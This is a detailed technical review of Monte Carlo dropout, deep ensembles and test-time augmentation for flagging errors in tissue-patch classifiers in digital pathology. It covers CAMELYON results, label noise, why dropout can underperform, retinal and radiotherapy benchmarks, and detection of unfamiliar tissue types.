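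The researchers divided the centres in two ways, training on three centres each time. In the weak shift, the two unseen centres used a scanner that was also present in training. In the strong shift, both unseen centres had scanners that the network had never met. The table gives the area under the accuracy-reject curve, averaged over five runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Test slides | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | Test-time augmentation |
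|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak shift, familiar centres | 0.911 ± 0.019 | 0.912 ± 0.013 | 0.917 ± 0.007 | 0.920 ± 0.014 |
| Weak shift, unseen centres | 0.938 ± 0.009 | 0.947 ± 0.011 | 0.935 ± 0.004 | 0.931 ± 0.017 |
| Strong shift, familiar centres | 0.906 ± 0.017 | 0.886 ± 0.030 | 0.918 ± 0.007 | 0.932 ± 0.005 |
| Strong shift, unseen centres | 0.940 ± 0.015 | 0.961 ± 0.009 | 0.964 ± 0.004 | 0.961 ± 0.002 |

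The ranking changes from row to row. Test-time augmentation was the best of the four at familiar centres in both divisions but the worst at the unseen centres of the weak shift. Monte Carlo dropout was the worst at the familiar centres of the strong shift, but it beat the single network at unseen centres in both divisions. The best result at the unseen centres of the strong shift, 0.974, came from a different method, an ensemble of networks trained by stochastic variational inference. This is a Bayesian method that learns a probability distribution for every weight.

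Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Only four of the twelve differences between a method and the single network are more than twice their standard error. All four occur under the strong shift, where all three methods beat the single network at the unseen centres, by 0.021 to 0.024, and test-time augmentation also beat it at the familiar centres.

That gain differed between the two centres. At one, the single network reached 0.893, test-time augmentation 0.897, Monte Carlo dropout 0.914 and the ensemble 0.932. At the other, the single network reached 0.954 and all three methods reached 0.970 or just above. Only the ensemble improved substantially on the single network at both centres.

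### Six test slides and an odd result

The familiar centres supplied only two test slides each, six in all for each division. Mehrtens and colleagues ranked each centre's slides by tumour area and picked the two in the middle. The standard deviations in the table come from five training runs with different random starting weights, all tested on the same six slides, so they don't measure how much the results would vary with other slides.

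The choice of slides affected the areas, which are surprisingly higher at the unseen centres than at the familiar ones. One unseen centre in each division had slides with an unusual amount of tumour. Many patches from those slides contained only tumour, which the network classifies easily, and proportionally fewer came from the edge of a tumour, where classification is difficult. When the researchers instead calculated balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on tumour and the accuracy on healthy tissue) for each slide and took the median, the single network fell from 85.5% at the familiar centres of the weak shift to 69.6% at the unseen ones. The table is therefore useful for comparing methods within a row, but the differences between rows are a poor measure of the effect of a new hospital.

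A further experiment casts doubt on the apparent gains at unseen centres. Mehrtens and colleagues trained on four centres and tested on the fifth, five times over, and ranked eight methods by the area under the accuracy-reject curve. The eight were the four in the table below, stochastic variational inference, and ensembles of Monte Carlo dropout, test-time augmentation and stochastic variational inference. These are the ranks at the centre left out, where 1 is best:

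| Centre left out | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | Test-time augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The single network ranked above Monte Carlo dropout and test-time augmentation at all five centres, and above the deep ensemble at three. On test slides from the four familiar centres, it ranked above the ensemble all five times. Ranks don't show the size of the gaps, which may have been tiny. Still, these results fit poorly with the paper's recommendation of ensembles as relatively consistent improvements, at least for rejecting uncertain patches. Monte Carlo dropout's lead at unseen centres in the first experiment also looks fragile, since it disappeared in all five of these tests.

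### When rejecting more patches stops helping

For every method, accuracy rose as the classifier rejected its most uncertain patches. It rose fastest at the start and often levelled off once the classifier had rejected about 20% of all patches. On a slide with 8,000 patches, that would still leave a pathologist 1,600 to check. Many of the most uncertain patches lay on the borders of tumours, so a pathologist might be able to review many of them together.

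Test-time augmentation was the exception to the steady rise, as its curve levelled off at the unseen centres of the weak shift once the classifier had rejected more than half of the patches. The curve for an ensemble combined with test-time augmentation did not rise steadily even at familiar centres.

Mehrtens and colleagues do not explain this, but their use of balanced accuracy makes it possible. Suppose a network finds 80 of 100 tumour patches and misses 20. If rejection removes 40 of the patches it found and only 5 of those it missed, 40 of the remaining 55 are correct, and accuracy on tumour drops from 80% to 73%. This can happen when the network's predictions are more confident on the tumour patches it misses than on those it finds. Test-time augmentation could produce that pattern if the network gave the same wrong answer for every altered copy of a missed patch.

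The methods ranked differently again on calibration. At the unseen centres of the strong shift, the expected calibration error was 3.8% for the single network, 3.9% for the ensemble, 4.7% for Monte Carlo dropout and 5.8% for test-time augmentation. All three methods had improved the accuracy-reject curve on those slides, but none reduced the calibration error. Thagaard and colleagues' ensemble had more than halved the calibration error at a new hospital, a benefit that did not replicate here.

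### Training on wrong labels

Mehrtens and colleagues also damaged the training labels on purpose, using the centres of the strong shift, and tested the networks on slides with the original labels. In one version they counted every patch that contained any annotated tumour as tumour, instead of requiring a quarter of its area. In two further versions they started from that set and reversed 25% of the labels, either at random across the slide or only for tumour patches on the border of an annotation. The border version is the most realistic, because that is where annotators tend to disagree. Median balanced accuracy came out as follows:

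| Training labels | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | Test-time augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 82.4% | 84.7% | 86.9% |
| Any tumour counts | 83.2% | 80.6% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| 25% reversed at random | 83.8% | 80.7% | 83.3% | 82.9% |
| 25% reversed at borders | 78.8% | 77.9% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

Test-time augmentation did best except when labels were flipped at random, and Monte Carlo dropout always came last. The ensemble beat the single network with the standard labels. On the sets with noisy labels, it never had an advantage in balanced accuracy, though its plain accuracy was slightly higher on two of them. The paper's claim that ensembles are more robust to label noise therefore depends on plain accuracy, which mostly reflects the many healthy patches.

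The random reversals also left all four poorly calibrated, with expected calibration errors of 26% to 27%. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a network that learns them gives even an obvious patch a confidence of about 0.75, although the network is right about 95% of the time. This underconfidence accounts for most of the calibration error. Averaging cannot remove it, because the predictions from every network in an ensemble and for every altered copy of a patch reflect the same bad labels.

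This experiment measured accuracy and calibration but did not test whether the uncertainty scores still found errors when the models were trained on bad labels, which a laboratory with imperfect annotations would most want to know.

### Further tests of the softmax score

Two benchmarks add evidence on tissue patches, though neither covers all three methods. Jaeger and colleagues compared the softmax score with Monte Carlo dropout on a large set of CAMELYON17 patches, averaging ten training runs because the results varied so much. With a ResNet-50, 50 dropout passes raised the misprediction AUROC from 0.892 to 0.906 on familiar data and lowered it from 0.712 to 0.700 on patches from a hospital absent from training. These small changes are much closer to Thagaard and colleagues' results than to the sharp drop to 0.626.

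They also tested a vision transformer, a type of network that splits an image into small squares and learns how they relate. With dropout passes, its AUROC rose from 0.981 to 0.989 on familiar data but fell from 0.786 to 0.644 at the new hospital. The fall is not good evidence against dropout passes, because they trained the dropout version separately and with a higher learning rate, and its accuracy at the new hospital was only 60.5%, compared with 83.4% for the version without dropout.

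*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) controlled for this by training all the networks in its main comparison with dropout and switching it on at test time only for Monte Carlo dropout. Its six medical datasets included PathMNIST, the small colorectal patches on which test-time augmentation did badly. Over five training runs, neither Monte Carlo dropout nor ensembles of three networks consistently found errors better than the softmax score. The ensembles were more accurate, classifying 85.3% of the PathMNIST patches correctly compared with 83.8% for a single network. Higher accuracy is useful, but it can raise the area under the accuracy-reject curve even when error detection is no better.

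Later comparisons of all three methods seem to use other kinds of data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses retinal images, and *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures* predicts radiotherapy outcomes for head and neck cancer.

### What a gain of 0.03 is worth

The table lists how much each method changed the misprediction AUROC relative to the single network, at a cut-off of 0.5, in the two studies that report this measure. It gives both of the conflicting figures for the Swedish patches.

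| Study and test patches | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | Test-time augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thagaard and colleagues, familiar hospitals | +0.014 | +0.013 | Not tested |
| Thagaard and colleagues, new hospital | +0.021 | +0.046 | Not tested |
| Thagaard and colleagues, colon cancer | +0.005 | +0.019 | Not tested |
| Pocevičiūtė and colleagues, Dutch | −0.172 | +0.030 | +0.018 |
| Pocevičiūtė and colleagues, Swedish | −0.157 or −0.191 | +0.012 or −0.013 | +0.009 or −0.018 |

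The ensemble is the safest choice in these tests, because its worst result is a loss of about 0.01. The results are mixed on whether it helps more in a new hospital. Its gain grew in Thagaard and colleagues' test but shrank or disappeared in Sweden. Mehrtens and colleagues found no gain at unseen centres under the weak shift but a clear gain at those under the strong shift. New scanners might explain this difference, but Mehrtens and colleagues' leave-one-out ranks do not support that explanation, because the ensemble ranked below the single network at one of the two centres whose scanner no other centre used.

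On the Dutch patches, the 0.03 difference in AUROC means that the ensemble would catch roughly 200 more of the 3,500 or so errors than the single network. This estimate assumes that the uncertainty scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the laboratory accepts having a pathologist recheck 20% of the patches that the network got right. Under these assumptions, the single network's AUROC of 0.798 corresponds to catching about 63% of the errors, and the ensemble's 0.828 to about 69%. The ensemble would still miss over 1,000 errors and requires five times the computation.

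Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 removed about 860 errors from the same patches without extra computation. That figure depends on half of the patches being tumour. On a mostly healthy slide, a lower cut-off could easily add more false alarms than it removes missed tumours. Even so, a laboratory should probably choose its cut-off on slides with a realistic mix of tissue before it trains five networks. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues similarly call an uncertainty score computed from one network's softmax output an appealing alternative to all three methods, and leave open whether the extra gains from those methods would matter in a clinic.

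## Why can Monte Carlo dropout do worse than the other two?

Monte Carlo dropout's uneven results on tissue patches may depend on where the dropout sits in the network, how little the forward passes differ, how their spread behaves on unfamiliar data, how dropout affects training, how it interacts with batch normalisation, and who chose the dropout rate. Most of these would explain why the method gains little over the softmax score, but few would explain how it could do much worse, as it did in Pocevičiūtė and colleagues' experiment.

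### Noise from dropout before the last layer

Thagaard et al. and Pocevičiūtė et al. both put a single dropout layer just before the network's last layer, so the earlier layers compute the same features for a patch on every pass. The last layer takes a weighted sum of these features, and the passes differ only in which features they leave out of the sum.

Write cᵢ for the contribution of feature *i* to the gap between the raw numbers for tumour and healthy, and *p* for the dropout rate. Each contribution survives with probability 1 − *p*, and the software divides the survivors by 1 − *p* to compensate for the missing ones. The gap on one pass is

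g = Σ cᵢzᵢ / (1 − p)

where zᵢ is 1 if the feature stays on and 0 if it does not. The average of zᵢ is 1 − *p*, so the average gap is Σcᵢ, the same as without dropout. The variance of zᵢ is p(1 − p), and the software draws each zᵢ independently, so

variance of g = Σ cᵢ² × p(1 − p) / (1 − p)² = p/(1 − p) × Σ cᵢ²

At a dropout rate of 0.5, the factor p/(1 − p) is 1, so the variance is the sum of the squared contributions. Here are three invented patches with four features each. The last two columns cover all 16 possible masks.

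| Patch | Contributions | Score without dropout | Standard deviation of the gap | Average score | Standard deviation of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing features | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Conflicting features | 2, 1.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.95 | 2.7 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Faint features | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The first two patches have the same softmax score, but the second patch's scores vary more under dropout because its features conflict, which the softmax score doesn't show. The third patch's prediction is the closest to 50/50, yet its scores vary the least because it has no large contributions for dropout to remove. Sample variance would therefore rank it as the safest of the three, while a mean-based score would correctly rank it as the least certain.

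None of these numbers depends on how familiar the tissue is. If a patch of fat necrosis produces the same feature values as a tumour, its dropout passes will have the same distribution as the tumour's. Dropout in earlier layers varies the features and might expose some of these cases. But Mehrtens and colleagues put dropout after every block of layers and still got mixed results, so placement cannot be the whole explanation.

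The noise can also be very small. ResNet18 has 512 features before its last layer. If they all contribute equally to a gap of 3, the standard deviation of the gap is only 0.13, and about 95% of passes give a score between 0.94 and 0.96. If instead 271 features each add 0.1 and the other 241 each subtract 0.1, the gap is still 3 but its standard deviation is 2.3.

### Many masks of one trained network

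With 512 features there are 2⁵¹² possible masks, but they all share one set of trained weights. As a result, sampling around one network gives less varied predictions than training again from a new random start, as Fort and colleagues found in experiments on photographs.

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) makes a related mathematical argument. Dropout gives probability only to the trained weights and to copies of them with some entries set to zero. The resulting distribution therefore has many peaks even when the true posterior has only one, which the paper calls "a design artefact". In one test, the researchers fitted a curve made of ten bell-shaped pieces, each with its own weight. None of the 1,024 possible ways of zeroing these weights reproduced the true curve, so dropout gave it zero probability.

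That zero probability matters less than it may seem, because a deep ensemble of five networks also gives zero probability to every setting of the weights except five, and it often finds errors well. A more relevant criticism is that the dropout masks come from a fixed distribution, which the training data don't change. Le Folgoc and colleagues interpret dropout as a changed model in which the user assumes in advance how often each weight is zero. In that interpretation, part of the spread in the predictions reflects the user's assumption rather than the training slides.

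Some evidence from pathology suggests that separate networks help where a single network does not. Tchokponhoue and colleagues trained slide classifiers on one CAMELYON cohort and tested them on the other. They report that a single model's uncertainty may not be enough under this shift, while their ensemble's uncertainty still detected likely errors. The study compares ensembles with single models in general, so it is only indirect evidence about dropout.

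If the passes lack diversity, Monte Carlo dropout should more often fail to help than make results worse. If every pass gave the same score, the average would equal that score, and any uncertainty measure computed from the mean would have the same AUROC as it does with the single network.

### Spread that stays flat away from the data

Epistemic uncertainty should rise where there are no training examples. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested this in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* by fitting small networks to a wavy curve with no training points in the middle of its range. They compared dropout with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled by a slower, more exact method.

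With 15, 50 or 150 training points, the two Bayesian models gave wider 95% intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout intervals had roughly the same width everywhere. A version with two input variables gave the same result. The dropout network made its largest errors in a hole in the data, but its variance there was no higher than elsewhere.

Training from different random starts changed the fitted curve but left the spread of predictions just as flat. Combining the networks from those starts produced wider intervals where data were missing, and the shape of the intervals came even closer to that of the Bayesian models when the networks had trained without dropout. Most of the widening that dropout failed to produce therefore came from the separate starts, which supports using an ensemble.

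Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, give a mathematical reason for part of this behaviour. They extend and correct an analysis that Ian Osband presented at a workshop in 2016. Their simplest network adds up K weights, applies dropout to them and learns to predict a list of numbers with average ȳ. After training, the variance between passes is

K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (K(1 − p) + p)²

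where *p* is again the dropout rate. When K is large, this is close to p/(1 − p) × ȳ²/K, which is the last-layer formula for K equal contributions. The variance depends on the dropout rate, the size of the network and the size of the output. Neither the number of training examples nor the noise in them appears in the formula.

Verdoja and Kyrki's experiment with 500 weights and training numbers averaging 10 roughly matched the formula. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula gives a variance of 0.050, and they measured 0.058. Raising the standard deviation of the training numbers from 1 to 10 increased the measured variance only to 0.076, while raising the dropout rate to 0.5 more than tripled it. They found similar behaviour in a small network with several layers. They also noted that non-linear layers after the last dropout layer can weaken the link between spread and output size, which is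 an argument against placing dropout only at the end.

These experiments all involve regression, where the network predicts a quantity and the spread of the passes is the only sign of uncertainty. A tissue classifier's average score can also indicate uncertainty, since it may be close to 0.5 on unfamiliar tissue even if the spread does not increase. Djupskås and colleagues used small networks and a single dropout rate, and they call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method.

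Real patient data partly support the theory. *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, the radiotherapy study, retrained its networks on progressively larger groups of patients. The variance and mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout did not fall for any of the four predicted outcomes. But those from deep ensembles fell for only one, so ensembles hardly came closer to the textbook expectation that these measures fall as training data increase.

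### Dropout during training can cost accuracy

Adding dropout layers to a network designed without them can make it worse before anyone measures its uncertainty. Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Shifts 2.0*, trained networks to outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain MRI scans. They scored the overlap with the experts' outlines, adjusted for the volume of the lesions, so that higher is better:

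| Test scans | Trained without dropout | Trained with 50% dropout, switched off for testing | Trained with 50% dropout, five dropout passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar hospitals, development set | 68.5 | 59.7 | 60.7 |
| Familiar hospitals, evaluation set | 67.6 | 63.9 | 61.8 |
| New hospital, development set | 49.3 | 48.4 | 44.7 |
| New hospital, evaluation set | 55.8 | 54.4 | 50.1 |

Training with dropout reduced the overlap on all four sets, and the five passes reduced it further on three of them. The researchers suggest that training was unstable, or that the network was already too small and dropout restricted it too much.

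Even so, the dropout passes helped identify the network's errors. They improved a joint measure of error and uncertainty (lower is better) on all four sets, for example from 8.76 to 6.77 on the new hospital's development scans. An ensemble of five networks trained without dropout did better still, at 4.66. Part of dropout's improvement may come from the choice of uncertainty score, because the researchers used entropy for single networks and a measure of disagreement for groups of predictions.

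Monte Carlo dropout does not always reduce accuracy. In the same benchmark, a network that predicted a cargo ship's power consumption was slightly more accurate with dropout than without it. On tissue images, however, Mehrtens and colleagues' networks lost some balanced accuracy with dropout.

This explanation does not work for Pocevičiūtė and colleagues' experiment, because they trained all five of their ResNet18 networks with the dropout layer. Any loss of accuracy from dropout therefore affected the single-network baseline too.

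### Batch normalisation

During training, batch normalisation rescales values using the average and variance of the current batch of images, and stores running averages of both for use afterwards. *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018) explains why this can clash with dropout.

If a unit's values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, dropout at a rate of 0.5 zeroes half of them and doubles the rest, which raises the variance to 2. The batch normalisation layer after it stores that variance during training. After training, dropout normally stops and the variance returns to 1, but the layer still divides by √2, so its outputs are 29% too small. Such errors can build up from layer to layer.

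A DenseNet, another standard image network, misclassified 22.6% of the small photographs in CIFAR-100 without dropout and 31.5% with a dropout rate of 0.5 before some of its batch normalisation layers. Recalculating the stored averages with dropout switched off reduced the error rate to 27.0% without changing any weights. The error rate was 23.5% when the only dropout layer came after all the batch normalisation layers.

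The variance mismatch between dropout and batch normalisation is sometimes a reason to avoid dropout, but it is a poor explanation for bad results from Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on at test time, so the variance matches what the batch normalisation layers stored during training. The mismatch harms the same network when dropout is off, so in a comparison on one set of weights it would weaken the softmax baseline and make Monte Carlo dropout look better. It also cannot arise in the two studies that use dropout only before the last layer, because no batch normalisation follows it there.

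A coding error could do much more damage. Common deep-learning software has one switch that puts a whole network into training mode. Using it to turn dropout back on also makes the batch normalisation layers use statistics from the current batch instead of their stored averages. A patch's score then depends on which other patches are in its batch.

Suppose a feature is usually 6 for tumour and 2 for healthy tissue, and a batch normalisation layer has stored an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. In evaluation mode, the layer turns the typical tumour value into 1 and the typical healthy value into −1. If a batch in training mode contains only tumour patches from one slide, the batch average is 6, so the layer turns a typical tumour patch into 0 and removes most of the evidence for tumour. Leaving the network in evaluation mode and switching on only the dropout layers avoids this problem.

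Some researchers deliberately use the randomness of batches to estimate uncertainty. *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks* (2018) proposes Monte Carlo batch normalisation and gives it a Bayesian justification similar to dropout's. In *On Batch Normalisation for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2020), Mukhoti, Dokania and colleagues found that this method fails to capture epistemic uncertainty when the batches are large. They also proved that adding batch normalisation does not change the optimum of the objective behind Monte Carlo dropout, so the two are compatible in theory.

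### A dropout rate borrowed from another network

Pocevičiūtė and colleagues took their dropout rate of 0.5 from Thagaard and colleagues, who had used a larger network. They acknowledge that this rate may not be the best for ResNet18, but think it unlikely that Monte Carlo dropout would have outperformed the other methods with a better one.

The variance of the noise that dropout adds is proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the dropout rate. This factor is 0.11 at a rate of 0.1, 0.25 at 0.2 and 1 at 0.5. A user who copies a rate of 0.5 from someone else therefore sets the scale of the uncertainty without looking at the data.

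For finding errors, however, the scale matters less than the order of the patches. If dropout comes only before the last layer, changing the rate after training multiplies the variance of every patch's gap by the same factor, so the order of the patches by variance stays the same. The order can still change when the softmax converts the gaps into scores between 0 and 1, and training with a different rate would also produce different weights. But the formula is no reason to expect a better rate alone to turn a very poor uncertainty score into a good one.

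Even researchers who tune the dropout rate usually do so for accuracy. The radiotherapy study tried five rates from 0.1 to 0.5 and kept the one that best predicted the outcome, which was 0.2 for two of its models and 0.1 for the other two. On tissue images, Mehrtens and colleagues used an automated search, but Monte Carlo dropout still ranked last at most of the held-out centres. Bad tuning is therefore a plausible cause of some weak results, but improving it has not reliably fixed them.

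### The same recipe with opposite results

Thagaard et al. and Pocevičiūtė et al. used the same dropout setup on the same CAMELYON16 test slides. In the first study, Monte Carlo dropout found errors slightly better than the softmax score. In the second, at a cut-off of 0.5, its AUROC was about 0.626 with every uncertainty score, compared with 0.798 for the single network.

The mean-based scores make the second result especially strange. If *g* is the gap without dropout and *v* is the variance that dropout adds, the average tumour score is approximately

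1 / (1 + e^(−h)), where h = g / √(1 + πv/8)

For the patch with conflicting features, *g* is 3 and *v* is 7.5, which gives 0.82. The exact average over its 16 masks is 0.81.

The formula shows that dropout pulls every average towards 0.5. If *v* is the same for all patches, their order does not change, so the AUROC of a mean-based score equals that of the single network. The order also stays the same if the standard deviation of the noise grows in proportion to the gap. Two patches can swap places only if the features of one conflict more than those of the other, as in the first two rows of the earlier table. Some such swaps could improve error detection or slightly worsen it, but a fall of 0.17 would require a huge number of them.

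Using only 50 passes also adds too little random error to explain the worse performance. If the scores for a patch have a standard deviation of 0.27, the standard error of their average is 0.27/√50, or about 0.04. Extreme noise could make that error matter more by pushing the averages for different patches closer together. But the network was trained with the same dropout, so passes that noisy would have given it a high training loss.

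Pocevičiūtė and colleagues also report little correlation between softmax confidence and the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout. With dropout only before the last layer, the two should normally be closely related. This suggests that something besides dropout differed between the ordinary predictions and the dropout passes.

The whole network may have been in training mode during the dropout passes, which would have made each patch's features depend on the other patches in its batch. This would fit the results well, because the single network, the ensemble and test-time augmentation don't need training mode and would not have been affected. But nothing in the paper indicates that this happened, and its description mentions activating only the dropout layer.

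Another possibility is that the software shuffled some of the patches between the two sets of runs, which would have matched many dropout uncertainty scores to the wrong patches. The unexplained mismatch between sample mean uncertainty and entropy on the Swedish patches makes a data-handling problem slightly more plausible, but it is not evidence of this particular one.

A third possible explanation is the size of the network. ResNet-18 has 512 features before its last layer and ResNet-50 has 2,048. If all features contribute equally, the standard deviation of the gap is 4.4% of its size in ResNet-18 and 2.2% in ResNet-50, which is small in both. Network size could explain the fall only if the contributions of ResNet-18's features cancelled each other out far more.

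The common mistake of confusing the chances of dropping and keeping a unit cannot explain the result, because the two are equal at a rate of 0.5. Forgetting to scale up the remaining contributions would not explain it either, because that would halve the average gap, apart from any constant term in the last layer, and leave the patches in much the same order.

Two checks on the original network would probably settle the matter. With the dropout rate set to zero, the Monte Carlo dropout code should reproduce the ordinary softmax scores exactly. At a rate of 0.5, the average of the passes should rise steadily with the ordinary score, apart from some scatter. Until someone runs these checks, 0.626 is weak evidence about Monte Carlo dropout in general. The small changes that Jaeger and colleagues measured with their ResNet-50 are much closer to what the formula predicts.

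### Retinal photographs

Studies of medical images other than tissue give a better idea of whether Monte Carlo dropout usually comes last. *Beyond Accuracy*, a benchmark of more than 242,000 retinal photographs, tested all three methods on age-related macular degeneration, diabetic retinopathy and glaucoma. It trained only a final linear layer on top of large pretrained networks with fixed weights, and again applied dropout before the last layer, at a rate of 0.1.

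The benchmark measured the error rate among the images that the classifier keeps, averaged over all possible shares of images kept, so lower values are better. The first model is DINOv2, a network pretrained on everyday images. The second is RETFound-Green, which was pretrained on retinal photographs. The third is DINOv2 with a final layer trained on the focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult images.

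| Model and disease | Softmax score | Monte Carlo dropout, spread | Ensemble, spread | Ensemble, entropy | Test-time augmentation, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, macular degeneration | 0.126 | 0.128 | 0.154 | 0.142 | 0.052 |
| DINOv2, diabetic retinopathy | 0.167 | 0.178 | 0.190 | 0.165 | 0.184 |
| DINOv2, glaucoma | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.106 | 0.078 | 0.042 |
| RETFound-Green, macular degeneration | 0.162 | 0.152 | 0.181 | 0.172 | 0.072 |
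| RETFound-Green, diabetic retinopathy | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.194 | 0.155 | 0.236 |
| RETFound-Green, glaucoma | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.071 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| Focal loss, macular degeneration | 0.122 | 0.168 | 0.165 | 0.126 | 0.132 |
| Focal loss, diabetic retinopathy | 0.163 | 0.250 | 0.269 | 0.164 | 0.267 |
| Focal loss, glaucoma | 0.072 | 0.120 | 0.171 | 0.081 | 0.116 |

For the first two models, Monte Carlo dropout stayed within about 0.013 of the softmax score and once beat it by 0.010. It beat the ensemble's spread in eight of the nine rows. Compared with the ensemble's entropy, a mean-based score, it did better in three rows, tied in one and did worse in five. The benchmark did not report entropy for Monte Carlo dropout, so part of that gap may come from the choice of score rather than the method.

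The ensemble was also unusually limited because its five members were final layers on top of the same fixed network, so they shared one feature vector for each image, just as the dropout passes did. With the ordinary training loss, a linear layer on fixed features has only one minimum, so starting from different random weights makes little difference. The ensemble's poor performance here is therefore weak evidence about ensembles of fully separate networks.

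Test-time augmentation was the only method that changed the features, and it had the largest gain over the softmax score and one of the largest losses. Its gain came partly from better classification, because this measure depends on accuracy as well as on the order of the uncertainty scores.

With the focal loss, Monte Carlo dropout was clearly worse than the softmax score for all three diseases. The patch with faint features suggests why. The focal loss tends to discourage extreme scores, so many gaps may have been small. When gaps are small and the noise grows with them, more confident predictions have a larger spread, which is the opposite of what is needed to find errors. The benchmark did not test this explanation, but it would also explain why the ensemble's spread failed on the same model while its entropy did not.

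### Outcomes after radiotherapy

*An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures* is more favourable to Monte Carlo dropout. Its networks used scans and clinical information to predict swallowing problems, dry mouth, two-year survival and two-year tumour control in patients with head and neck cancer. Most also used the radiation dose or the outlines of organs and tumours. The researchers used 50 dropout passes, ensembles of ten networks and 50 altered copies of each case.

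For swallowing problems, the model was about 80% accurate on all test patients. Removing the half with the most uncertain predictions raised accuracy above 90% with both Monte Carlo dropout and the ensemble. Both methods were also more accurate on the more certain half for the other three outcomes. The ensemble's uncertainty matched its accuracy best overall, but Monte Carlo dropout did almost as well.

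Test-time augmentation was the unreliable method this time. For swallowing problems, it lowered the predictions' AUROC from 0.88 to 0.80, compared with 0.86 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.87 for the ensemble. The researchers suggest that their alterations made little sense for some inputs. For example, random noise may imitate a poor scan, but it is a less realistic change to a planned radiation dose.

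The test groups were small, with 241 patients for the two side effects and 85 for survival and tumour control. The study also did not rank patients by the single network's uncertainty, so it cannot show whether the dropout passes found errors that the ordinary score would have missed. It does show that Monte Carlo dropout, with a dropout rate chosen for each model, can come close to a deep ensemble and beat test-time augmentation on the same patients.

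## Do the methods recognise tissue types absent from training?

Deep ensembles usually recognise unfamiliar tissue better than the softmax score of a single network, and Monte Carlo dropout sometimes does. Methods that measure how far a patch lies from the training data often outperform both ensembles and dropout. Researchers have done little to test whether test-time augmentation can recognise unfamiliar tissue.

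### A new tissue type or a familiar one from a new scanner

A classifier always misclassifies a tissue type that has no label, so a laboratory should flag every patch of that tissue. It should flag patches from an unfamiliar scanner only when the classifier gets them wrong, because the classifier can still recognise tissue that has a label, such as tumour. *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava, 2024) calls the arrival of a tissue type that has no label a semantic shift and the effect of an unfamiliar scanner a covariate shift.

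Both cases occur in *Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology* (2022). The researchers trained a classifier to separate two lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and ran it on cancers from other organs. Without any uncertainty estimate, it correctly labelled 98.6% of 700 squamous cell cancers and 76.3% of 2,456 adenocarcinomas. Flagging all of these slides as foreign would have discarded more than 2,500 correct labels. They also ran it on 4,015 tumours that were neither type, so either label was wrong.

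Whether a tissue counts as unfamiliar depends on what the labels mean. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats breast and colon adenocarcinomas as unfamiliar to a lung classifier, because "lung adenocarcinoma" would be a wrong diagnosis. The 2022 paper accepts "adenocarcinoma" as the right answer for the same cancers. Both choices are reasonable, but a detector that does well under one does badly under the other.

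### Lymphoma in lymph nodes

In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks*, Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens (2020) trained networks to separate normal lymph node tissue from breast cancer metastases, then tested them on nodes containing lymphoma. Lymphoma fits neither label, but it can resemble normal tissue because it is a cancer of the immune cells that fill a healthy node.

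Their own method, the multi-head network, has one shared body and several output layers, called heads. A special training loss distributes the training signal among the heads so that they specialise in different examples. One pass then gives several predictions. The AUROC here is the chance that lymphoma gets a higher uncertainty score than familiar tissue, and the brackets give the reported intervals:

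| Method | AUROC | False-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.842 (0.775–0.913) | 45.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.883 (0.815–0.941) | 48.3% |
| Deep ensemble, ten networks | 0.868 (0.799–0.929) | 43.4% |
| Multi-head network, ten heads | 0.917 (0.863–0.965) | 28.9% |

Monte Carlo dropout had a higher AUROC than the ensemble but the worst false-positive rate of the four methods. The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the first three methods is unreliable. In the squamous-cell test of Thagaard and colleagues, the ensemble did better than the single network and dropout did worse. The multi-head result seems more reliable because it leads on both measures, which Linmans and colleagues attribute to the heads specialising.

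In *Predictive uncertainty estimation for out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology* (2023), Linmans, Elfwing and colleagues tested whether networks trained on CAMELYON could detect diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, and whether networks trained on prostate biopsies without colorectal tissue could detect that tissue in other prostate biopsies. They also combined the patch uncertainties into one score per slide. Deep ensembles did best on tissue very unlike the training slides, but multi-head networks could beat them on the harder task of detecting tissue more similar to those slides.

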